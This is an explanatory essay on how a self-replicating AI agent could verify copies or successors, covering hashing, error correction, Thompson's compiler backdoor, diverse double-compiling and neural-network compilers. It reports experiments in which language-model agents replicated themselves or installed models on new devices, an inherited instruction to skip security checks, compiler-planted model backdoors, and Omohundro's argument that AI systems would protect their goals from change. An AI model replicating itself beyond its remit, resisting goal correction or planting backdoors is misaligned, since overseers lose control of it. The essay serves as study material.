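# Trust in self-replicating AI: what an agent can verify when it makes a copy or successor, and what it must take on trust

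## What an agent must check when it makes a copy of itself

A self-replicating AI is a program that can start another running instance of itself or build a different program to carry on its work. Suppose such a program is about to start a second one on a distant machine, with no communication between them afterward. The second program will make its own decisions, and the first will be unable to observe or correct them. The first program must therefore check what it can about the second before starting it, and assume the rest.

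For decades this was a question about imaginary machines, but it is now partly an engineering question. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built on large language models that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and model parameters. Some of these systems also rewrite the procedure that produces the next change. In one experiment from the survey, Roesner and Kohno tested Hyperagents, a system in which one part edits the whole system, including itself. They gave it tasks that used self-signed certificates (credentials that no outside authority vouches for), and the editing part added a standing instruction to skip the security check on encrypted web connections. The inheritance mechanism worked correctly and passed this instruction to later versions, which then wrote insecure code on new,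 harmless tasks. Further rounds of improvement on clean tasks did not fix the problem.

### The terms

The *parent* is the agent that makes another agent. A *successor* is any agent that the parent builds to carry on its goal, whether identical to the parent, altered or more capable. A *copy* is a successor that the parent intends to be identical to itself in program and stored data. A copy with errors is still a copy, and the parent would like to know, among other things, whether its copy has any.

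The *copying process* is everything that turns the parent into a running successor. It includes the command that duplicates a file, the disk, the software tools that read and write the disk, the processor that executes the program, and any training along the way. Theorists often set part of this aside. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) leaves hardware out of its description of an agent, provided the hardware is adequately guaranteed to run the software faithfully. That is a sensible condition for proving a theorem, but a real parent has to either check the hardware or rely on it without checking.

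*Verification* means establishing a property of the successor by examining it, testing it or proving something about it. *Trust* means relying on the successor's future decisions without having checked each one. The two are compatible, since a parent can verify a general property of the successor and trust its decisions on that basis. Trust is demanding because of how much it covers. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement that a particular action is allowed from giving that agent general permission to act. To give general permission, an agent has to affirm every judgement of that kind the other agent could ever make, including those about situations that have not come up yet.

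Some authors define trust more narrowly. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from March 2013, one mathematical system trusts another when it can prove that the other is sound, meaning that everything the other proves is true. In *Tiling Agents*, markovial and Bagiński apply this definition to agents that reason by logic. Demski and colleagues define trust by preference: a parent trusts a successor if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to make any of a stated set of modifications to it. A successor can meet one definition without meeting the other. A parent that knows almost nothing about its successor might trust it in the preference sense because it sees no change worth making, while a parent that has proved its successor's reasoning sound might still want to change it if the set of modifications includes a better design.

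We can describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The function for a chess program might be the number of games it wins. A stronger preference for an outcome means that its number is higher and that the agent picks its actions accordingly, which doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

That leaves *self-modification*, in which an agent changes its own program. Although there is only one agent before the change and one after it, the old program is in the same position as a parent that builds a successor and is then replaced by it. Its last decision is which program runs next.

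*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts this view into equations. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and the full text of the program that should run next, *c′*. To stay as it is, the agent must write out its own program again every time. The environment then returns the program that will actually run, *c*. The copying process is whatever happens between *c′* and *c*, and nothing in the model guarantees that the two are equal.

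*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also groups these cases together, using the term "robust delegation" for an agent that learns over time, one that makes a large improvement to itself and one that builds a powerful tool. The initial agent and its successor each have all the power in a different respect, because the initial agent decides exactly what to build and the successor is much more intelligent.

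The one remaining difference is that a parent that builds a separate successor, unlike one that overwrites itself, still exists afterwards and may be able to repair or switch off what it built if it has any contact with it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, called self-modification a very sensitive action for a related reason. A faster algorithm benefits the agent for its entire future, and a subtle mistake in the goal does damage for just as long.

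### Two registers and a successor

A small example, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, helps to separate the issues. Two registers, which are storage cells that hold one number each, start at 0. The parent's utility function assigns 20 to setting them to numbers with sum 8 and product 12 (2 and 6, in either order), 0 to leaving them alone, and −1,000 to any other setting.

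Suppose a parent agent must write down two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, and it may build a successor to do the job. If the parent has already worked out the answer, it can write a successor that only stores a 2 and a 6, and there is little left to trust. More trust is needed when the parent leaves the successor to work out the answer, because the parent then does not know which numbers the successor will write. At best it knows something general, for instance that the successor writes only numbers that it has found to have sum 8 and product 12. The parent could easily find numbers this small itself, but here they stand for a plan that it could not have found, or could not have found in time.

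The penalty is large so that a parent that cannot tell a good successor from a bad one can reasonably choose to build neither. One wrong setting cancels the gains from fifty right ones, while doing nothing carries no penalty.

### Four questions about the successor

The central claim to test is that the parent must rely on the copying process because it cannot verify the result. Whether either part of that claim is true depends on what "the result" means, and a parent could be asking about at least four things.

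An agent can check whether its copy has the same program by comparing the two files position by position. If they match everywhere, the agent has verified the result, whether the copying process was reliable or just lucky. But the comparison itself depends on a tool, and the distant machine may end up executing something other than the file the agent compared.

An agent must check whether its copy will behave the same way, because an identical program can produce different results in a different situation. Suppose the parent's program adds 2 to the first register and 6 to the second. Starting from 0 and 0, that earns 20. If an exact copy runs after the parent has finished, the registers go to 4 and 12, with sum 16 and product 48, and the copy loses 1,000. Different programs can also produce the same result. One might solve the equation x² − 8x + 12 = 0 while another tries pairs of small numbers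 until a pair fits. The two may not share a line of code, but both leave 2 and 6 in the registers.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the complete structural description that a self-replicating machine needs of itself from the complete functional description that a self-improving AI needs. The functional description covers how the AI processes inputs, where it makes errors and how it responds to changes in itself. A parent that holds its own source code has the complete structural description, but it may still be unable to predict what that code will do on a new input. The first half of the claim therefore looks much stronger for behaviour than it did for files.

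Good behaviour on familiar jobs does not show that a successor pursues the same goal. If the example also includes a counter that records the payments, one successor might rank outcomes by what the registers hold and another by what the counter shows. As long as writing a 2 and a 6 is the only way to raise the counter, nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. If both are given direct access to the counter, the successor that ranks outcomes by the counter has no further use for the registers. Omohundro described a chess program with the same defect, which would raise its stored tally of wins instead of playing chess.

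In this case the parent could probably find the difference by reading the two programs, because the utility function would sit in one identifiable line. Omohundro expected that the first such systems might have goals that are only implicit in some algorithm, and then there may be no such line to compare. An exact copy seems to avoid this problem, since it contains whatever the parent contains, but the same text may not always give the same goal. If a program's goal is to raise the counter on *this* machine, those words refer to a different counter once the program runs on another machine.

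*Was the parent sound to begin with?* Suppose the parent's addition routine has a fault and returns 8 for 3 + 4. Since 3 × 4 is 12, the parent concludes that 3 and 4 meet both conditions. It then makes a perfect copy, which has the same program, behaves as the parent would and ranks outcomes by the same utility function. The copy writes 3 and 4 and loses 1,000. A rehearsal would not have caught the fault, because the parent would have checked the copy's answer with the same faulty routine.

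In this case the second half of the claim is bad advice. The parent may well be unable to verify its own soundness, but relying on the copying process doesn't help it do so. The more faithful the process, the more surely the copy inherits the fault, much as the instruction to skip security checks was passed on in Roesner and Kohno's experiment. The problem is even harder for a parent that acts on formal proofs, because Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove its own soundness.

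### Where the questions came from

Interest in structure came first. The mathematician John von Neumann presented a theory of self-reproducing machines in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, as *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts. Arthur Burks edited the posthumous book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which appeared in 1966. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself, when factories ordinarily seem to make products simpler than themselves. Interest in proof followed with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. The design lets a program rewrite any part of its own code once a built-in search has found a proof that the rewrite is worth making. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) counts it among the direct predecessors of current work on self-improvement. Omohundro shifted the focus to goals. He argued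 in a 2007 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, and then in the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, that self-improving systems would try to protect their utility functions from change. In the talk, he said such a system would do this partly by copying its utility function and locking the copies away in safe places.

Successors became a subject in their own right in 2011, when Ring and Orseau published their model. Yudkowsky spent much of a talk at that year's Singularity Summit on what *AI reflection problem* describes as building an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself on that basis. His 2013 paper with Herreshoff turned this into a problem about *tiling*, in which a property persists through a chain of successors because each agent has no wish to change it in the next. Two years later Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued that a parent has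 to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, since a parent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, so Demski and colleagues work with agents that maximise expected utility. Pu and colleagues, writing about existing systems, warn that earlier verification results may no longer hold once a system has changed the mechanism that produces its next version, a problem that a single act of copying does not raise.

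## Making an exact copy and checking that it is exact

A machine that builds another machine needs a plan to work from. If the new machine is also going to build machines, it needs the plan too, so the plan seems to have to contain a drawing of itself, which contains a smaller drawing, and so on without end. Von Neumann found a way to avoid this regress in the late 1940s, and self-copying programs still use it.

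### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among loose parts, which it could pick up and put together. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the design as three working units and a tape:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of a machine and builds that machine out of the parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting what is on it.
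- The controller, C, starts the other two in the right order.
- The tape, written φ(A+B+C), holds a description of A, B and C.

When the machine reproduces, C first starts B, which makes two duplicates of the tape. C then starts A, which reads one duplicate and follows it to build a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and separates the new machine from the parent. The new machine has everything the parent had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

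A follows the description on the tape as instructions, while B copies it as a row of marks, whatever they mean. Because B makes the new machine's tape this way, the tape has to describe only the three units and not itself.

The copier, B, doesn't need to interpret what it copies. This is useful when the parent consists of billions of numbers produced by training, because any file-copying command can duplicate them even though nobody can say what most of them do. But B also copies mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a machine with a further unit, D, which does some other job and plays no part in reproduction. An error in the tape's description of A, B or C can produce a child that can't reproduce, while an error in the description of D produces a child that reproduces normally and passes the altered D to all its descendants. For a parent trying to preserve its goal, an error in D is worse,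 since a child that can't reproduce doesn't pass its error on.

Copying a file on a computer is not self-reproduction in von Neumann's strict sense, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the operating system does the copying. An AI that duplicates its own files relies on the operating system too, so most of its constructor and copier is software written by other people.

### A program that prints itself

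The same division of labour fits into one line of code. Programmers use the word *quine* for a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. Zhang and colleagues give an example in the programming language Python, and a slightly shorter version is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a piece of text under the name `c`. The second half, `print(c % c)`, uses that text twice. To the left of the `%` sign, the text is a template in which Python replaces `%r` with the text on the right and turns `%%` into `%`. To the right of the sign, the text is data, which Python inserts unchanged, with quotation marks around it. The output is the original line, character for character.

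The effect of a mistake depends on where in the line it falls. If somebody adds a comment, `# draft`, at the end of the line, outside the quoted text, the program still prints the original line, so the child lacks the comment. If somebody instead misspells `print` as `prnt` inside the quoted text, the parent still runs, because the second half of its line has the correct spelling. But it prints a child with `prnt` in both places, and the child stops with an error message. Testing whether the parent runs would not reveal this mistake, but comparing the parent's text with the child's would.

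Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that quines, programs that print their own text, exist. Let *f* be any mechanical procedure that turns the text of every program into the text of some program. By the theorem, at least one program *e* behaves exactly as its transformed version *f(e)* does. In symbols, φₑ ≃ φ_f(e), where φₑ is what *e* computes and ≃ means that both sides give the same output for every input. To get a quine, let *f* turn any text *x* into a program that prints *x*. Then *f(e)* prints the text of *e*, so *e* does too.

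A programmer can therefore write a program as though it had access to its own full text, and can have it print that text, count its characters or compare it with another file. Self-reference does not prevent a parent from holding a complete and correct description of its own code.

### Errors in copying

Real copying processes make mistakes. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. If, for illustration, the copying process gets one bit wrong in every 10¹⁵ on average and the errors are independent, each copy contains an average of 0.00112 errors. About one copy in 900 would then have at least one error.

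That may be acceptable for a single copy, but if each copy makes the next one and nobody checks, the errors accumulate. Over 1,000 generations, the expected number of errors is 1.12, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.12), or about 67%. That chance passes 50% at around generation 619.

The number of wrong bits in a copy is a poor guide to the damage. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for model parameters, changing the last bit turns 0.5 into about 0.504, and the model would probably behave almost exactly as before. Changing the first bit of the exponent (the part that sets the size of the number) turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could easily make the output useless. An error that makes the output useless is safer in one respect, because anyone who runs the copy will notice it.

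Copying some agents takes much less data. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* points out that small text files, on the order of 50 KB, define agents such as OpenClaw, which adds software around an existing model to make it better at long tasks. At the error rate above, a 50 KB copy has about four chances in ten billion of containing an error. But a single error could raise an agent's spending limit from 100 to 900, because the digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit in the standard text encoding. An agent that copies only its text files also leaves out the model that reads them, and a different model might act on the same instructions quite differently.

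Error correction lowers the risk by storing extra bits. The simplest method stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which at the rate above has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for each bit, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for each copy of the whole 70-billion-parameter model. Over a thousand generations the probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, provided that each generation repairs its triplets before passing them on. Practical codes need far less space. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single wrong bit and detect any two.

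These tiny probabilities hold only if errors are independent. A software bug that writes the same wrong value to all three places defeats the vote, and so does a faulty processor that miscounts it. In real systems, such faults are likely to matter much more than the 10⁻¹⁸ chance of independent errors.

### What a matching hash establishes

A parent that detects an error in a copy can discard the copy and make another instead of repairing it. When the original and the copy are on one machine, the parent can compare them bit by bit. When the copy is on a distant machine, the two machines can send less data by comparing cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the result, and a file with accidental damage has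 about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of giving the same value as the original.

The parent can therefore hash its own 140-gigabyte file and send the resulting 32 bytes to the distant machine, which hashes the file it received and compares the two values. In the example above, the parent would have to remake about one copy in 900, and the 67% risk over 1,000 generations would practically disappear. Deliberate substitution is harder to guard against than accidental damage, because the protection depends on how difficult it is to construct a different file with the same hash, and that difficulty can't be worked out with a simple probability calculation.

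A matching hash shows that the bits the hash program read at the destination are almost certainly the same bits somebody used to compute the reference value. To conclude anything more, the parent must make a further assumption.

One assumption is that the reference value came from a good file. If the parent's file already had an error when the parent hashed it, a copy that matches perfectly will contain the same error. This risk is greater in a long line of copies if each generation hashes its own file afresh before copying. If a bit on the disk changes after one check and before the next hash, the new reference includes the error, and no later comparison will find it. The descendants can avoid this by passing down the first ancestor's 32-byte hash and checking every file against it. That hash can also be corrupted, but a corrupted hash will almost certainly match no file, so the parent would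 reject a good copy rather than accept a bad one. Given the payments in the two-register example, rejecting a good copy is the better mistake.

The parent also relies on the hash program. A corrupted compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, could produce a hash program that always reports a match. Still, the hash check leaves the parent with much less to trust. A plain implementation of SHA-256 takes one or two hundred lines and can be tested against published values, and the parent can run several versions by different programmers. The parent does not need the network or the disks that carried the 140 gigabytes to be reliable, because the check will catch their errors. For the contents of a file, then, the parent can verify the copy and has to trust only the small part of the process that does the verifying.

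It is harder to avoid trusting the hardware. A matching hash shows only that the file was identical when the hash program read it, and a memory fault may alter the model afterwards. The remote machine may also report a stored hash instead of computing a new one. To rule this out, the parent can send a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number joined to the whole file. A correct answer is good evidence that the machine has access to the file, but no evidence that it is running that file rather than another.

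### Why identical weights can behave differently

Even when the right file is running, a language model's parameters, or *weights*, only partly determine its output. The order of additions can also matter, because a computer rounds the result of each one. In the bfloat16 number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. A model's output depends on enormous numbers of such sums, and different processors do the additions in different orders. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter. But a language model produces text one piece at a time, and when two candidates for the next piece are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one it picks. The rest of the text can then differ too, because the model bases each new piece on what it has already written.

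Many systems choose each piece of text partly at random, so two runs of one model can differ even on the same machine. Rounding can also change the output. A parent can remove much of this variation by fixing the random numbers, the order of operations, the software and the type of processor. It can then give the original and the copy the same inputs and require identical outputs. Under those conditions, even one difference is a sign that something has gone wrong.

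A parent may change the weights on purpose when it copies them. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Researchers at Anthropic used it to run models on cheap household devices, according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would shrink from 140 to about 35 gigabytes, and its hash would no longer match the original's. The parent could quantise its own weights first and use the hash of the smaller file as the reference, but a match would then show only that the conversion and transfer went as planned, not that the smaller model behaves like the larger one. In the terms used here, the smaller model is an altered successor.

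Instructions and memory can change a copy's behavior more than rounding does. Anthropic researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, the task of getting another model running on unfamiliar hardware. When one instance got stuck, the system started a new one and gave it the earlier instance's error logs, debugging notes and record of attempted strategies. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The researchers did not retrain the weights, so a hash of them would have matched in every generation even though the success rate rose by at least 16 percentage points.

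The inherited notes helped in that experiment, whereas the inherited instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment did harm. A parent that wants an exact copy should therefore hash the instructions, the stored notes and the surrounding software along with the weights. It cannot hash the inputs the copy will receive later, because they don't exist yet.

### Experiments with language models

Several groups have tested whether language models can set up working copies. Moving a file of weights, the job of von Neumann's copier, is routine. Most of the difficulty is in the constructor's job of getting an unfamiliar machine to run the model, which means finding the right software, resolving version conflicts and fitting the model into the available memory.

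The most detailed test of full copying is by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They combined each of 32 language models with the same *scaffolding*, a program that lets a model plan and issue commands to a computer. They asked each system to create a separate running copy with the same functionality, without giving it a detailed procedure. The system had to transfer its code and weights, install what the model needed, start the model and then start the scaffolding. In most cases it began by exploring its surroundings to find out what it consisted of and how it ran.

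Pan and colleagues required the copy to keep working if the original stopped, so they mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet could copy its scaffolding, but the parent and the copy would both stop when the company switched off its server.

Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 replicated. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. In an earlier test by the same group, in 2024, Llama3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90%, according to Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. Ten trials are enough to show that a system can replicate, but they are weak evidence that it can't. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time, so some of the other 21 may also have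 been able to replicate.

The success rates show little about whether the copies were exact, because Pan and colleagues counted a trial as successful when the model and the scaffolding were running on the target device and responding to queries. Their definition requires a copy with the same functionality, but this criterion hardly tests for it. A copy with some damaged weights or missing instructions could pass if it still answered. The criterion also doesn't measure the copy's goals. In the earlier test, the researchers also instructed copies to replicate, which gives some evidence about whether that ability survives copying. But a copy that replicates on request may still differ from its parent in its other behaviour.

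Other evaluations test only parts of replication. Pan and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on sub-tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) also consists of component tasks. Such tests can identify the step at which a model fails, but they are less useful for checking whether a finished copy is faithful, because they may not produce one.

The experiments on household devices come from Zhou and Freeman (2026), *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In one, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, meaning that the weights loaded and the installed model could generate output. According to 华尔街见闻, Qwen3.5-9B was installing Llama3.1-8B, so the experiment tested whether a model could install a different model, not whether it could copy itself.

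The most ambitious experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices on an isolated network. GLM-5.2, a larger model, had to install Llama3.1-8B on one machine after another. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the full cycle, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

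GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. The machines also required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The Dispute Index records an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. He has a good case on the narrow question of copying, because the model that made the decisions never copied itself, and the model that arrived on each machine was a different and much weaker one. The researchers write that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They did show that a model can carry out the constructor's job repeatedly on new machines, which may be most of what a small enough model still needed to replicate itself.

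Here too, success meant a working installation, and the reported results do not compare goals or behaviour on later tasks. A much smaller trial gives some idea of what this criterion can miss. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, installed a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, quantised to 4 bits, on a cheap home computer. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model loaded and responded, which would have counted as running inference. It followed the rules, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. The full-precision original might have made the same mistake. To find out, somebody would have to give both versions the same instructions and compare what they do.

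## Copying with a tool that may be corrupted

A parent that checks its copy with a hash relies on the program that computes the hash, and another tool produced that program. People write programs as *source code*, text that a trained reader can follow but a processor can't run. A *compiler* translates the text into an *executable*, a file of numerically encoded instructions for the processor. Most compilers are executables too, so somebody had to translate each of them with an earlier compiler.

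Suppose a parent has read every line of its own source code and found nothing wrong. It then compiles the code for a new machine and sends the compiled program, which it has not checked.

### Thompson's argument

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that a compiled program can differ from its source in a way that no reading of the source will reveal. He began with a harmless case. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, whose code number is 11. To add `\v` to a C compiler that is itself written in C, they must first put the number 11 in the compiler's source. After compiling it, they can replace that number with `\v`. The definition now looks circular, but the existing compiler translates `\v` as 11, so the next compiler and every later one contain the number even though the source no longer does.

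Thompson then hid a backdoor in the same way. He made the compiler add a password that he knew to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have found the addition. So he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations into any compiler it compiled. The inserted code has to reproduce itself, which it can do for the same reason that a quine can print itself. After compiling this version once, Thompson could restore the compiler's original source. The altered executable would still put both alterations into every new compiler built with it, even from clean source.

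A parent's goal could be lost in copying this way. In the two-register example, the source code might rank outcomes by what the registers hold, while a corrupted compiler produces an executable that ranks them by the counter. The parent could not detect the change by rereading the source code, because the source code is correct.

Other obvious checks also fail. The copy's hash will match the parent's if both executables contain the alteration. Testing is unlikely to help, because the alteration acts only on one or two particular programs. Reading the executable takes a lot of work and requires a display tool that may also be corrupted. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler (2010) notes that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, which turns executables into readable instructions.

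Thompson did build the altered compiler. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) shows that his code, finished by June 1975, takes only 99 lines and a 20-line script. Another group at Bell Labs took the compiler and noticed that it grew slightly when it compiled itself, because of a bug in the alteration that a more careful version would have avoided. They tinkered with it until the alteration stopped reproducing, possibly without ever realising what it was.

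Tools other than compilers can carry the flaw too. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put one in a utility that only removes unneeded information from finished programs. The flaw spread through rebuilt versions of the utility to almost every executable in a Linux installer.

### Diverse double-compiling

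Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not write entirely yourself. Wheeler's dissertation develops a check that Henry Spencer suggested in 1998. The check makes this problem much more manageable, but it requires a second compiler from an independent source.

Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and T the executable of the second compiler. Write c(*s*, B) for the executable that results from compiling *s* with compiler B. In the simplest case, the makers of A say that they built it from *s* using an earlier build of the same compiler. The check then goes as follows:

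1. Compile *s* with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the checker probably has the wrong source or settings, or a compiler whose output varies from run to run.
2. Compile *s* with T to get a new compiler, X = c(*s*, T).
3. Compile *s* with X to get another, Y = c(*s*, X).
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will usually look completely different, since T chooses different instructions than A would. Wheeler gives the example of a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2, which two compilers will almost certainly turn into different executables that both print 4. X and an honest A are likewise two translations of the same source, in this case a compiler's, so they must produce the same output when the checker gives them *s* to compile. A produces A, as step 1 confirmed, and X produces Y, so Y and A should be identical.

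If A is corrupted, it contains instructions that *s* does not describe. A took no part in making X, so X lacks those instructions. Y therefore lacks them too, and the comparison fails. Step 1 alone would not have caught this, because a corrupted A inserts the same instructions into its output and reproduces itself exactly.

If the makers built A with a compiler whose source code, *p*, differs from *s*, the checker first compiles *p* with T and then uses the result to compile *s*. The checker then compares the output, c(*s*, c(*p*, T)), with A.

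Wheeler proved formally that, given certain assumptions, a match means A is a faithful translation of *s*. T must handle the source language correctly and must not contain an alteration that affects these compilations, though it can be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way. The compiler that T produces must always give the same output for the same input. The checker must also trust the comparison program and the machines that run the check. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the cause may be something harmless, such as a date stored in the file.

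A match also doesn't show that the source is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how people found in 2016 that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. A compiler whose source openly described that behaviour would pass the check. Somebody still has to read the source after a match, but the reading is worth doing because the match shows that the source corresponds to the compiler being run.

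Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. The check exposed the corruption. Jeremiah Orians, who works on building compilers up from tiny programs, objected that the method needs either a trusted compiler or two compilers without a common compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that his dissertation explains how to get them, and that Orians's approach and his own support each other. Orians is right that the method needs this assumption, but it is much weaker than trusting A alone, because an attacker would have to corrupt A and T in matching ways, and the checker can choose T after the attack.

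How much weaker depends on how different the compilers are. Developers applied the method to the GNU Mes C compiler on three Linux-based systems, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. The GCC versions share a history, though, and the systems shared many components. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent.

### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte program

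Exact comparison works only if compiling the same source twice produces the same file, and often it doesn't. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) lists timestamps, build folders and language settings as common causes of the differences. A *reproducible build* removes them. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, several parties can then build a program separately and agree on whether somebody has tampered with the official version.

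In May 2026 the developers of Debian, a large Linux-based system, began blocking new packages that others could not reproduce (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Borisov reported a success rate of over 98% at the time in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The Reproducible Builds report for May 2026 explains that checkers need to reproduce the files Debian distributes, because building a package twice on a test system shows that the build is repeatable but not whether the official build machine was compromised.

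Agreement among many builders is weak evidence that a program is clean if they all use the same compiler. If a thousand people compile clean source with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file. Reproducible builds can expose a compromised build machine, but exposing a compromised compiler takes a different compiler or a different starting point.

Guix, another Linux-based system, has a different starting point. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a graph of more than 22,000 packages that traces back to a single program of 357 bytes. This program turns pairs of digits into bytes, so the text `58` becomes the byte 58. Its source is a list of such pairs with comments, and a patient person could check the program against it by hand, so Guix's developers count the 357 bytes as source code. From there, each program builds a slightly more capable one, through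 simple C compilers up to GCC.

The Guix developers acknowledge that their build relied on more than the 357 bytes. It also needed a driver program of about 25 megabytes, roughly 73,000 times as large, and a Linux kernel to run everything.

### Where the regress ends

The processor sits below the software. Thompson warned that flaws become harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in microcode, the processor's built-in instructions, would be almost impossible to find. Evron (2009) made a similar point to Wheeler on a mailing list, saying that the chain continues until "at some point you take something on blind faith". Wheeler answered that "compiler" can cover other components, so the check extends to them. This works well for software, but testing whether two chips are identical is much harder. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a way to sabotage a processor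 that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

Independent tools reduce the trust that remains, so "blind faith" is still too strong a term for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each compiler has a 1% chance of carrying an alteration that would spoil the check. If the compilers are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.01% for two and 0.0001% for three. Now add a 0.1% chance that they all ran on a processor that corrupts the result. The total risk is about 0.11% with two compilers and 0.10% with three, so the parent would gain more from repeating the check on a different kind of processor than from adding a third compiler.

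For compiled programs, a parent can verify a copy against the source by using a second process, though it then relies on the two processes not sharing a flaw. The claim that a parent must trust the copying process because it cannot verify the result is therefore only partly right for these programs.

### Compilers for neural networks

Trained neural networks also often go through a compiler, which merges or rearranges their calculations so that they run quickly on a particular processor. A parent may have confirmed with a hash that its weights arrived intact, but that check doesn't cover the compiled model, which is a new file.

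Security researchers at Cambridge connected Thompson's attack to machine learning in *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a corrupted compiler that gave image and text models a hidden response to certain inputs. Those inputs triggered the response in 100% of cases, and the models' output on ordinary inputs did not change. Inspecting the training data or the original weights would not have revealed the flaw, because the compiler added it later. The researchers conclude that a user needs assurance about every stage, from the data to the hardware.

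A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also change what a model does. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies official, unmodified compilers and distinguishes three standards for them. Let M(x) be the original model's scores for the possible answers to an input x, and let C(x) be the compiled model's scores.

- Under the strictest standard, M(x) = C(x) for every possible input.
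- A weaker one requires only that the top-scoring answer is the same for every possible input.
- The weakest requires the same top-scoring answer for every input in a finite sample. This is the only one of the three that testing can establish.

Researchers tried three compilers on three image-recognition models and two types of processor, with 100 random inputs each time. The scores always differed slightly, by about one part in a million at most, but the top answers always agreed. This agreement doesn't rule out a compiler that occasionally changes the answer. One that did so on 3% of inputs would still pass a test of 100 inputs about 5% of the time.

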